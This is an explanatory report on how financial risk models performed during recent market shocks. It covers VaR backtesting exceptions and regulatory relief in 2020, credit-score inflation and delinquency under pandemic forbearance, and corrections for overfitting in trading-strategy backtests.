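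In hindsight, the VIX predicted exceptions, but it would have been harder for a bank to know in February 2020 how much to raise VaR for each point on the index. A bank that had estimated the effect of recent exceptions from its 2019 results would have found a weaker relation than the one that held in March. Still, the evidence does not support treating the exceptions as pure bad luck. The market probably caused a burst of exceptions that no standard model would have avoided, and slow models probably prolonged it.

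### Should the exceptions have counted?

The multiplier would have risen at many banks when their VaRs, and therefore their capital requirements, were already increasing. To prevent this, US regulators told affected banks in March and April 2020 that they could keep using their December 31, 2019, multiplier until September 30, 2020.

The US rule lets a regulator notify a bank in writing that it should use a different adjustment. In deciding this, the regulator generally considers whether there has been a "regime shift". The agencies' bulletin, reproduced in regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020), lists as examples abnormal changes in interest or exchange rates, major political events and natural disasters. The agencies said they needed more time to find the causes of the exceptions.

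After collecting data from the banks, regulators went further and excluded every exception from March 6 to March 27. Exceptions outside these dates still counted because regulators judged that most came from month-end valuation changes or risks specific to one bank. The cap on multipliers reduced total capital requirements for market risk by about $3.3 billion, or 9%.

The main argument for relief is that capital requirements should not deepen a slump. A bank that has just lost money and faces a higher requirement can comply by selling assets, lending less, or declining to buy what its customers want to sell. If many banks do this at the same time, prices fall further. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said the Fed's adjustments were meant "to encourage and allow banks to expand their balance sheets".

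Another argument against raising the multiplier is that it is meant to make up for a bad model. If an exception reflects an extraordinary market, a higher multiplier corrects for an error the model didn't make. The multiplier also applies to stressed VaR, so a bank would have had to hold more capital against a figure that already assumed a crisis.

However, a backtest that omits regime changes measures a model only in calm periods. For example, two banks might each have two exceptions outside the period from 6 to 27 March. During that period, the first bank raises its VaR quickly and has one exception, while the second reacts slowly and has eight. The full count puts the first bank in the green zone with three exceptions and the second in the red zone with ten. Excluding those 16 trading days, when the difference between the models was easiest to see, leaves both banks with two exceptions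 and makes their models look equally good.

The actual banks' counts, from none at BNY Mellon to eight at Wells Fargo, suggest that something of this kind was lost. Part of the range must reflect what the banks held rather than how good their models were, but a blanket exclusion removes the chance to investigate how much. It may also weaken banks' incentive to build models that react quickly, if they expect regulators to exclude the exceptions again in the next crash. Staff at one of the institutions that granted the relief wrote the official study of the episode, and a finding that markets were mainly to blame also supports the decision to grant it.

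On March 30, 2020, UK regulators gave banks capital relief while keeping backtesting exceptions on record. Under the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), new exceptions could still raise a bank's multiplier, but the bank could offset the increase by holding less capital against "risks not in VaR", a separate requirement for risks that its model leaves out. This kept the total requirement from jumping, but it also reduced the capital for omitted risks during a crisis, when a bank is most likely to discover them.

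The UK method seems the better of the two for judging how good the models are. A regulator can temporarily set the capital penalty to zero and still keep the count of exceptions.

### How the new rules might have behaved

Capital requirements would probably have risen less in March 2020 under the FRTB than under the existing rules, because expected shortfall already assumes stressed conditions. Desk-level tests could have had the opposite effect. Osborn (2020), in the special report *FRTB*, describes a hypothetical large regional bank where most desks had chosen to use their own models before the crash. The bank has more than 30 exceptions by the end of April, its desks lose permission to use the models, and the switch to the standard formula forces it to sell into a falling market.

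This case is fictional. The average bank in the Federal Reserve study had about six exceptions, and a single desk would have needed more than 12 at the 99% level to fail. But under the actual rules, the multiplier does rise in small steps, while a desk that loses its approval moves to a different calculation. Ordinary increases in volatility therefore cost banks less after the reform, but failing the backtest may cost them more.

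To deal with this, the FRTB allows supervisors to adjust the multiplier in exceptional conditions and to let desks keep using models that have failed, as Abboud and colleagues point out. The new rules thus provide for the kind of decision made in 2020. Someone still has to decide during a crisis whether a model has failed or markets have changed, although both are usually true in a regime change.

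### Later shocks

Regulators did not extend the exclusion to later turbulence, which put pressure on banks' backtests, according to *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market* by Zanders, a consultancy that advises banks on such models. There seems to be no public study of bank exceptions in August 2024 or April 2025 comparable to the one for March 2020, so it is uncertain whether banks had a similar run.

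Historical simulation with 250 days of data, applied to a holding of the S&P 500, gives a rough idea of how hard those shocks were for a slow model. On August 5, 2024, when Japanese shares fell by 12%, the S&P 500 fell by 3.0%. Its third-worst daily fall of the preceding year was less than 2%, so this loss was an exception.

In April 2025, after the US government announced large new tariffs, the same model would have had three exceptions in six trading days:

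| Date | VaR | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2025 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| April 4, 2025 | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| April 10, 2025 | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The VaR barely changed between the first day and the last, although the index had lost more than 10% in the first two days. Pritsker described the same slow response for October 1987. Three exceptions are fewer than the eight that historical simulation had for US shares in the first quarter of 2020. They would have left a bank in the green zone if it had no more than one other exception in the year. A real bank also owns bonds, currencies and hedges, so it could have had more or fewer exceptions.

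Danske Bank, Deutsche Bank and PNC moved the stress period for their stressed VaR to 2020, but most large banks continued to use the 2008 crisis, according to Risk.net's *Danske, Deutsche and PNC pin SVAR to Covid-19*. The rules require the period that is worst for a bank's current positions, which implies that 2008 was still harsher than 2020 for most large banks, despite that year's record-breaking days. The markets that moved most in 2020 were not necessarily those where these banks had the most at risk.

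## Credit scores under pandemic relief, 2020 to 2025

Banks' market models underestimated losses in March 2020, but their credit models soon overestimated loan losses. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, the highest rate since the Great Depression, yet fewer borrowers fell behind on their loans. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021) note in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?* that missed payments usually follow the business cycle, because people who lose their jobs struggle to pay. Relief programs kept that from happening in 2020. They also raised credit scores, which made some borrowers look safer than they would be once the relief ended.

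### The defaults that never came

Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, measured how far a standard model would have missed. They fitted it to US mortgages from 2006 to 2017:

$$D = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U + \beta_2\,\Delta HP + \Gamma_1 X + \Gamma_2\,(U \times X) + \Gamma_3\,(\Delta HP \times X) + \varepsilon$$

$D$ is 1 if the borrower is at least 30 days behind and 0 otherwise. $U$ is unemployment in the borrower's state, $\Delta HP$ is the change in local house prices, and $X$ contains the credit score and measures of debt. The product terms allow unemployment and falling house prices to affect heavily indebted borrowers more.

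Given the conditions of the pandemic, the model predicted that 6.85% of mortgages would be delinquent in April 2020, and more than 3% in every month up to May 2021. The actual rate fell, and stayed below 2% from May 2020 on. The average gap of 3 percentage points amounts to at least 1.5 million borrowers.

The model used the actual unemployment rates and house prices, so a bad economic forecast did not cause this error. The model's historical data included the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and it matched the delinquency rates of those years well. But in that crisis the government helped households only after many had already defaulted, so the data contained no example of mass unemployment with immediate relief.

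The main relief for borrowers was forbearance, which lets them pause payments and make them up later. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, owners of federally backed mortgages could get it by stating that the pandemic had caused them hardship. Federal student loans went into forbearance automatically, and many lenders offered it voluntarily on car loans and credit cards. By May 2021 more than 70 million people had entered forbearance and skipped $86 billion in payments. The government also spent about $267 billion on stimulus checks and an estimated $585 billion on unemployment benefits, while lockdowns left people with fewer ways to spend money.

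A comparison of similar mortgages supports the view that forbearance prevented defaults. The CARES Act covered government-backed mortgages, which are capped in size. Among loans near the cap, forbearance was 1.6 percentage points more common for those the law covered, and the shortfall in defaults was 0.7 percentage points larger.

Forbearance also changed what "delinquent" meant in the data. If a borrower was up to date when forbearance began, the law required the lender to keep reporting the loan as current, even if the borrower then paid nothing. For every ten mortgage delinquencies that the model predicted but the data did not show, about 14 borrowers in forbearance were skipping payments, so the forecast was not too high when measured by skipped payments. Some of these borrowers would probably have paid if skipping had carried a penalty, and about three quarters of mortgage borrowers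 who entered forbearance had left it by May 2021. The borrowers who skipped payments had not defaulted in the usual sense, but a backtest would also have been wrong to treat them as ordinary good customers.

### Reserves for losses that did not happen

Banks set aside money for loans they expect to go bad. On January 1, 2020, most large and mid-sized US banks adopted a new accounting standard, Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL), which requires them to estimate losses over the whole life of each loan. The old standard let them wait until a loss was probable, and in 2008 that had left reserves too low when the losses began.

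The new standard made reserves more sensitive to economic forecasts just before those forecasts worsened sharply. *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021) tracked the reserves of banks that had adopted the standard. The table shows changes as a percentage of reserves at the end of 2019, excluding the one-time increase when the standard took effect.

| Loan type | First half of 2020 | July 2020 to June 2021 |
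|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | +71% | −47% |
| Business loans | +100% | −71% |
| Home mortgages | +82% | −72% |
| Commercial property | +56% | +12% |
| All loans | +76% | −49% |

At banks still using the old standard, reserves rose by only 32% in the first half of 2020 and barely fell in the following year.

The totals for all insured banks show how little of the expected loss arrived. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures US bank deposits and publishes the banks' combined results. Provisions are the amounts banks add to their reserves, and net charge-offs are the loans they give up on, minus what they recover. According to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021*, the figures were:

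| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | $132.3 billion | −$31.0 billion |
| Net charge-offs | $54.1 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Net charge-offs as a share of loans | 0.50% | 0.25% |

Banks lost 0.52% of their loans in 2019 and a slightly smaller share in 2020. In 2021, their provisions for loan losses were negative, meaning they took money back out of reserves and counted it as profit.

These figures are an imperfect test of the models. Managers can adjust a model's estimate, and reserves cover losses for years ahead, so a bank would not expect to use all of them by the end of 2021. In the spring of 2020, nobody knew how much relief Congress would provide or how long it would last. Still, such a large, early reversal is consistent with the overprediction that Cherry and colleagues measured.

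Overestimating defaults costs a bank less than underestimating them, but it can lead the bank to refuse loans. Loudis and colleagues found little evidence that the new standard had reduced lending. Other rules had let banks delay most of the standard's effect on their capital.

### How relief raised credit scores

Credit scores are meant to predict defaults over the next two years, but they rely heavily on recent payments and on credit card utilization, the share of available credit a person is using. Both improved in 2020 for reasons that were unlikely to last two years.

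The average household score rose by seven points between March and September 2020, after staying at about 712 for a year and a half. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that the gains were largest at the bottom. The 5th-percentile score rose by 16 points, while the 95th-percentile score hardly moved. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to rise as much.

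Researchers disagree about why average scores rose. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, pointed to forbearance. Among people with low scores, recorded delinquencies fell most on mortgages and student loans, where the law required lenders to offer forbearance. Kowalik and colleagues thought that too few households had used forbearance to move the average. They gave more weight to lower credit card utilization, because a drop of 10 percentage points was associated with a rise of about nine points in the score.

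However, the paper estimates that lower utilization explains only about 30% of the increase for the lowest tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the others. It also leaves out student loans, the debt on which forbearance was most common. Its evidence that credit cards were a major cause of the increase is therefore stronger than its evidence that forbearance was not.

Higher credit scores could mislead lenders whether they came from stimulus payments or forbearance. Someone who paid off a credit card with a stimulus check was safer for a while, but might borrow again when the money ran out. A borrower in forbearance might be unable to pay at all, and the credit report would not show it. Goodman and colleagues warned in April 2021 that payment history had probably become a less reliable sign of risk, and that the higher scores were likely to fall once relief ended.

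Many lenders sort applicants into bands of scores, so small gains mattered most to people near a boundary. During the pandemic, 43% of people starting with scores between 580 and 619 moved up at least one band within a year, compared with 37% in the decade before, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

### A subprime band with fewer people in it

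The share of borrowers with subprime scores (here, below 620) fell from about 23% to 18% over the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2023, subprime borrowers were behind on 15.2% of their car debt, the highest rate since 2000. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of the rise in this rate came from people leaving the subprime group.

Suppose a score band contains 60 borrowers with a 16% risk of delinquency and 40 with a 2% risk, so the average risk is 10.4%. If 30 of the safer borrowers move up to the next band, the average for the remaining 70 rises to 14%, although nobody's risk has changed.

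Driscoll and colleagues sorted late-2023 car debt twice, once by borrowers' recent credit scores and once by their scores at the end of 2019.

| Band | Share of debt, recent scores | Delinquent, recent scores | Share of debt, 2019 scores | Delinquent, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
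| Prime (720 and above) | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

The overall delinquency rate is the same with either set of scores because the loans are the same. Credit cards showed a similar pattern, with a subprime delinquency rate of 15.4% using recent scores to classify borrowers and 9.5% using 2019 scores.

Some of this difference would have appeared even without relief, because the 2019 scores were almost four years old by then. A person who had a good score in 2019, lost a job in 2021 and stopped paying still counts as prime or near prime on the old scores, which lowers the subprime rate. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that fixed scores miss such declines, and they do not present 10.4% as the true rate.

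The table also gives no evidence that the upper bands had become riskier. On recent scores, the rate was slightly lower for prime borrowers and slightly higher for near-prime borrowers. The results show that a lender could badly misread a rising subprime rate, but they are not evidence that lenders had misjudged the borrowers who moved into higher bands.

### A shift too small to set off the alarm

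To calculate the population stability index (PSI), an analyst compares each score band's share of current borrowers, $a_i$, with its share in the development data, $e_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If no share has changed, the index is zero. Every change adds to it, whether a band grows or shrinks. With the car debt on 2019 scores as $e_i$ and the same debt on recent scores as $a_i$, the calculation is

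$$-0.071\,\ln\frac{0.169}{0.240} \;-\; 0.031\,\ln\frac{0.285}{0.316} \;+\; 0.102\,\ln\frac{0.546}{0.444} = 0.025 + 0.003 + 0.021 = 0.049$$

The result is about half the usual threshold of 0.1, and the credit card shares give an index of 0.04. The index for car debt would have reached 0.1 if the shift had been about 1.4 times as large, with the subprime share falling from 24% to 14%. Yet the subprime delinquency rate was almost 50% higher on recent scores than on the old ones.

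This is only an illustration, because it uses three broad bands and counts dollars of debt instead of borrowers. Lenders often use ten or more bands. Splitting a band can raise the index but never lower it, so the index might have crossed the threshold with more bands. But a lender normally compares its loans at two dates, and the subprime share of car debt fell only from about 20% to 17% over the pandemic.

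Even an index above the threshold would have been easy to misread. It does not show whether scores rose or fell, and an analyst who checked would have found that borrowers' scores had improved.

### Did the same score mean more risk?

People whose scores had risen during the pandemic turned out to be unusually risky. In *The Role of Credit Scores*, a 2023 essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Sánchez and Mori followed people whose score had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, this group's credit card delinquency rate moved much like the overall rate. Among people whose scores rose in 2020 and 2021, the gap between their rate and the overall rate became significantly wider than in the past.

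Sánchez and Mori call this evidence suggestive. They compared the group with all borrowers, most of whom had higher scores. A stronger test would compare people who had held a score of 640 for years with people who had just reached it.

VantageScore, which sells credit scores to lenders, rejected the idea that scores had become inflated. In *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023), the company's chief product officer, Rikard Bandebo, argued that a score ranks borrowers and is not meant to promise a fixed default rate. The default rate for each score band falls in good times and rises in bad ones. Within bands, people scored in September 2020 and followed for two years still defaulted less often than people scored in 2017 or 2018.

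The reply is right that lenders should expect calibration to change even if rank ordering holds, but a lender that approves everyone with a score above 660 depends on both. The two years also ended in September 2022, while student loan payments were still on hold, so they did not cover the period after relief ended. Bandebo expected many people who had benefited from forbearance to lose their higher scores.

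The St. Louis results also raise doubt about whether scores still ranked borrowers correctly by risk, since they would not have done so if people who had recently gained points were riskier than others with the same score. VantageScore, which had a commercial interest in the answer, published default rates by band but no Gini coefficient that could settle the question.

### The loans that lenders did not make

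Although credit scores rose in 2020, many lenders stopped lending to risky borrowers, which made default rates look even better. Bord and Nathe (2022) studied this effect on car loans, where about 40% of the debt is less than a year old, in *Delinquency Rates and the "Missing Originations" in the Auto Loan Market*.

New car loans to people with the lowest credit scores fell sharply in the spring of 2020 and were still low at the end of the year, even though lending to people with high scores had recovered. During 2020, delinquent loans less than a year old fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of all car loans, a much larger proportional drop than that of delinquent older loans, which fell from 2.4% to 2.1%. Forbearance was no more common on the newer loans, so Bord and Nathe attributed their greater improvement to the decline in risky lending.

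If delinquency on new loans had fallen only as fast as delinquency on old ones, the overall rate in June 2021 would have been 2.20% instead of 1.92%. The difference is about 30% of the total decline since the end of 2019. Bord and Nathe call this an upper estimate, and it depends on the assumption that relief helped old and new loans equally.

New car loans to people with subprime scores fell by about seven per 1,000 people relative to other borrowers, from a pre-pandemic level of 42. Lenders seem to have been more responsible for the drop than borrowers, because people with subprime scores made more applications for credit. However, the data do not show whether those applications were for car loans.

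Because of this selection, data from these years contain fewer risky borrowers, and those who did get a loan had passed stricter checks. A model fitted to loans from 2020 could therefore become too optimistic once lenders relaxed their checks, just as looser checks had made subprime models too optimistic before 2008. By the second quarter of 2021, even people with the lowest scores were taking out new car loans at least as often as in 2019.

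### Delinquencies after the relief

Delinquency rates on car loans and credit cards began to rise in the third quarter of 2021 and had reached or passed their pre-pandemic levels by early 2023. The gains in credit scores gradually reversed over the same period, according to *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025).

Misleading scores were at most one cause of the defaults. Higher car prices and interest rates raised monthly payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. Households also ran up more credit card debt, and card lenders had relaxed their standards. None of the studies separates defaults caused by scores that were too high from those that would have happened even with correct scores.

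Both rates had roughly leveled off by the third quarter of 2025, although car loans made in recent years were still performing worse than those from before the pandemic. But a research brief from the Philadelphia Fed found that, after adjusting for changes in who was borrowing, the likelihood of delinquency was still rising, especially for people with low to moderate incomes. The overall rate can stay stable despite this if safer borrowers make up a growing share of the total. Similarly, a rising subprime rate can exaggerate the trouble when safer borrowers leave the band.

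### Drop the data, keep it or adjust it

Anyone building a credit model after the pandemic had to decide how to treat data from 2020 and 2021. *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* (Breeden, 2025) reports that most lenders either dropped those years or kept them unchanged. Some examiners and model validators required lenders to drop the data, others wanted it adjusted for economic conditions, and others left the choice to the developers.

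Adjusting for the economy is difficult when unemployment and defaults move in opposite directions. Breeden tried an index of people receiving any income, including government support, but it could not capture the effects of forbearance. The alternative was to measure conditions from the defaults themselves, with an age-period-cohort model. Such a model splits the default rate into three parts:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)$$

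$F$ depends on the age of the loan, since few people default in the first months. $G$ depends on the vintage and $H$ on the calendar month. $H$ reflects everything that affected all borrowers that month, such as a recession, a stimulus check or a lockdown. Because a loan's age is the current date minus the date it began, it is impossible to tell from the data alone how much of a steady trend belongs to each of the three parts. Breeden therefore assumed that $H$ had no long-run trend.

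The method then takes two more steps:

1. Breeden arranged the data with one row for each loan in each month, and added $F(a) + H(t)$ to every row as a fixed quantity.
2. The scoring model had to explain only the risk that remained, using facts such as the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio and the ratio of debt to income.

Breeden fitted models to Fannie Mae mortgages from four two-year periods and tested each model on all four. In tests on 2020 and 2021 data, the adjustment raised the Gini coefficient of the logistic regressions by about 0.28, from around 0.45 to 0.73. It changed the coefficient by between −0.03 and +0.06 in tests on the other periods. The pattern was similar for Freddie Mac mortgages, which Breeden had not used to fit any model.

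Breeden says the adjustment helps because it stops a model from confusing the effects of relief with the quality of borrowers. That cannot explain most of the gain, because the model fitted to data from 2016 and 2017, before the pandemic, also gained 0.28.

A more likely reason is that the adjusted models included information about which months were bad. $H$ shifts every loan by the same amount in a given month, so it cannot change their order within the month. But if the test pools two years of monthly records, as it seems to, $H$ can rank all the records from a bad month above those from a good one. Suppose borrowers are identical, and 1% default in one month and 5% in another. A model that uses only the month has a Gini coefficient of 0.34 without distinguishing between individual borrowers.

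Breeden used the actual value of $H$ for every test month to keep errors in forecasting the economy out of the results. This is a reasonable way to study a scoring model, but a lender in 2020 could not have known those values in advance, and so could not have achieved the 0.28 improvement.

The results from tests on 2022 and 2023 are more useful to a lender deciding what to do with the pandemic data. The table gives the Gini coefficients for logistic regression and for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

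| Model | Data used to fit it | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2018–2019 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 2020–2021 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Boosted trees | 2018–2019 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Boosted trees | 2020–2021 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

Pandemic data hurt the boosted trees most, probably because a flexible model can learn more of a period's peculiarities. The adjustment reversed most of that harm but did not help logistic regression, and in every case a model fitted to the two years before the pandemic ranked later borrowers at least as well. For large mortgage portfolios, dropping the pandemic data therefore seems sound. A lender with few loans may not have enough data without it. Breeden reports larger benefits from the adjustment on other kinds of loans, but those results rest on banks' private data.

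Breeden works for Deep Future Analytics and introduced this kind of model to credit risk in 2007. The paper declares no conflict of interest, but Breeden has a professional stake in the method.

### Machine-learning models at UK banks

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. About 35% said performance had suffered (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, 2020). The survey covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021).

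The survey recorded the effect only as small or large, and the 35% figure does not separate lending models from those used for customer service or fraud detection. The survey also did not compare machine learning models with older ones, which needed recalibrating too. None of the banks thought machine learning had become less important, and half thought it had become more important.

Bholat and colleagues blamed both "data drift", a change in the inputs, and "concept drift", a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. The Bank of England recommended more continuous monitoring instead of one-off tests.

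A lender monitoring its model would have caught the first error of the pandemic within months, because fewer borrowers were defaulting than predicted. The obvious response, lowering the predictions to match, would have made the model too optimistic when delinquencies started to rise in late 2021. To avoid that, the lender would also have had to track how many of its "current" borrowers were not making payments.

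## Trading backtests from 2010 to 2026

Trading firms choose among far more candidate models than lenders or bank risk departments do. A computer can test millions of trading rules on the same price history, and the firm then invests using the one with the best record. If that rule later does worse than it did in the backtest, it may have had the best record only by luck, or it may have worked until the market changed.

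Before it invests, a firm can correct its backtests for luck if it knows how many strategies it tried, but it can't correct them for a change that is not yet in its data.

### The luckiest of 100

Even a worthless strategy can show a good Sharpe ratio by chance. If the true ratio is zero, the ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 0.45 over five years. One such strategy has only a 0.6% chance of showing a ratio above 1.13, but if a firm tries 100 independent ones, the best will show 1.13 on average.

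The figure follows from a formula that Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, derived for the highest Sharpe ratio among $N$ independent strategies with no skill:

$$E[\max] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left((1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right]+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right]\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, about 0.577, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 strategies, the large bracket is $0.423 \times 2.33 + 0.577 \times 2.68 = 2.53$, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives 1.13.

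| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 1.54 |

With five years of data, 45 attempts are enough for the best worthless strategy to reach a ratio of about 1.

Holding out data does not solve the problem if the firm can keep testing new strategies on it. Suppose the firm sets aside the last year and accepts any strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1 in that year. A worthless strategy has a 16% chance of passing, so if the firm tests ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

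The formula is too pessimistic because real attempts are rarely independent. In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They tested 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the size of loss that triggers a sale, and whether to buy or sell short. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices contained no pattern. The formula gives about 1.9 for 8,800 independent strategies and 1.27 for about 100. The result was lower than 1.9 because many of the combinations overlapped. For example, a rule that holds a share for four days makes much the same trades as one that holds it for five.

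### Two corrections for luck

The deflated Sharpe ratio raises the bar according to the number of attempts. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for two distortions: choosing the best of many results, and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The formula is

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-s\,SR+\frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

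$SR$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ is the number of periods, $s$ is the skewness of the returns and $k$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. $SR_0$ is the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the large bracket above by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, as the online tutorial *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) explains. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a confidence level between 0 and 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.95.

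The table uses a hypothetical strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 60 months. In the second row, its returns have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, like those of a strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally loses a lot.

| Monthly returns | Only strategy tried | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9% | 78% |
| Small gains, rare large losses | 98.6% | 71% |

The same record is convincing if the firm tried only one strategy, but weak evidence if it picked the best of 100. If returns are normally distributed, the best of 100 strategies would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 to reach 95% confidence.

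The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the winner of a backtest turns out to be mediocre on other data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it in five steps:

1. The analyst makes a table of daily profits and losses, with a column for every strategy tried.
2. The analyst cuts the table into 16 successive blocks of days.
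3. Eight blocks serve to select a strategy and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to divide them.
4. For each division, the analyst finds the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half and looks up its rank in the test half.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of divisions in which that strategy ranks below the median.

A probability of overfitting near 50% means that picking the rule with the best backtest was no better than picking one at random. The search on random prices scored 55%. When the researchers added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

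More data helps a good strategy stand out. With 99 worthless strategies and one that has a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability was 70% to 80% for 1,000 days of data and 40% to 50% for 2,000 days. These simulations exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers adjusted each worthless strategy to earn exactly zero over the whole period, so one that did well in one half had to do badly in the other.

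Both corrections require an accurate count of the strategies tried. If a firm tried 100 strategies and reports ten, the corrections will be too small. No firm knows how many strategies its competitors tried on the same prices.

Neither correction can detect a regime change that comes after the data end. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method assumes the backtest is correct. If the backtest leaves out trading costs or uses information unavailable at the time, the method treats the false profits as real. Each half of the 16 blocks also mixes early and late years, so the procedure is closer to a random hold-out than to an out-of-time test. The simulated share-trading rule that lost money in August 2007 was not overfitted, so it would have passed easily.

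### What happened to 888 algorithms and 215 bank products

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested how well backtests predict later results, using 888 algorithms written by users of Quantopian, a website for amateur and professional traders. It compared each algorithm's backtest on prices from 2010 to 2015 with its results from June 2015 to February 2016. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, individual measures of backtest performance explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance. The correlation between backtested and later annual returns was negative.

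The result is weaker evidence against the backtests than it looks, because nine months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio accurately. The standard error over that period is about 1.2. Even if nobody had overfitted and the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-year backtest would explain only about 8% of the variation in the later ratios. The observed 1% to 2% is still lower than that.

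The study's better evidence of overfitting is that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. A change in the market would not affect those algorithms more than others.

*Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) used much longer live records. It covered 215 rule-based strategies that 15 investment banks had sold to clients. A typical strategy might buy cheap shares and short expensive ones, or borrow in a currency with low interest rates and lend in one with high rates. The average strategy had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results.

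LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio of 215 strategies was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. The median fall in a strategy's ratio was 73%. Eighteen strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, and 65 returned less than the risk-free rate. Those 65 were not necessarily bad strategies, because if all 215 had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would show a negative ratio over 4.6 years by chance.

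These figures may be too favorable. Banks later withdrew many such products, and the withdrawn ones had lost 90% of their backtested ratio, according to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*. Investors typically allowed for a 50% drop in the ratio.

Luck alone could have produced a drop of this size. Over 10.7 years the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.31, so a fall from 1.20 to 0.31 is about 2.9 standard errors. By the formula for the luckiest strategy, a bank would have had to try roughly 300 independent versions of each product for the best one's backtest to overstate its Sharpe ratio by that much, which is a large number but feasible for a computer search.

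The most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. This points to overfitting, since more settings give designers more chances to fit a strategy to chance patterns in past data. The financial crisis was not the main cause. When Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before each launch with the three years after, the median loss was still 62%, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The blog's writers helped develop the deflated Sharpe ratio, so they had some interest in blaming overfitting. LeCompte cautions that markets may also have adapted to the strategies.

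### Telling luck from a changed market

If a strategy did well in a backtest only by luck, its performance should worsen as soon as the period used to choose it ends, whatever the date. A change in the market should instead hurt many similar strategies at the same time, including ones that nobody tuned.

Published research shows signs of both overfitting and copying by other investors. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, 2021) looked for features that predict how much a published stock-picking strategy will deteriorate. Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the loss of Sharpe ratio. That fits either explanation, because later researchers may have searched harder for results and investors may have copied newer strategies faster. Measures of overfitting, such as how many operations a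 strategy's signal requires, explained a further 15%. Measures of how easily other investors could exploit the strategy added little.

A newer study, Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), puts more weight on market conditions. It examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025. After every strategy was adjusted to 10% volatility, the average return was 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after.

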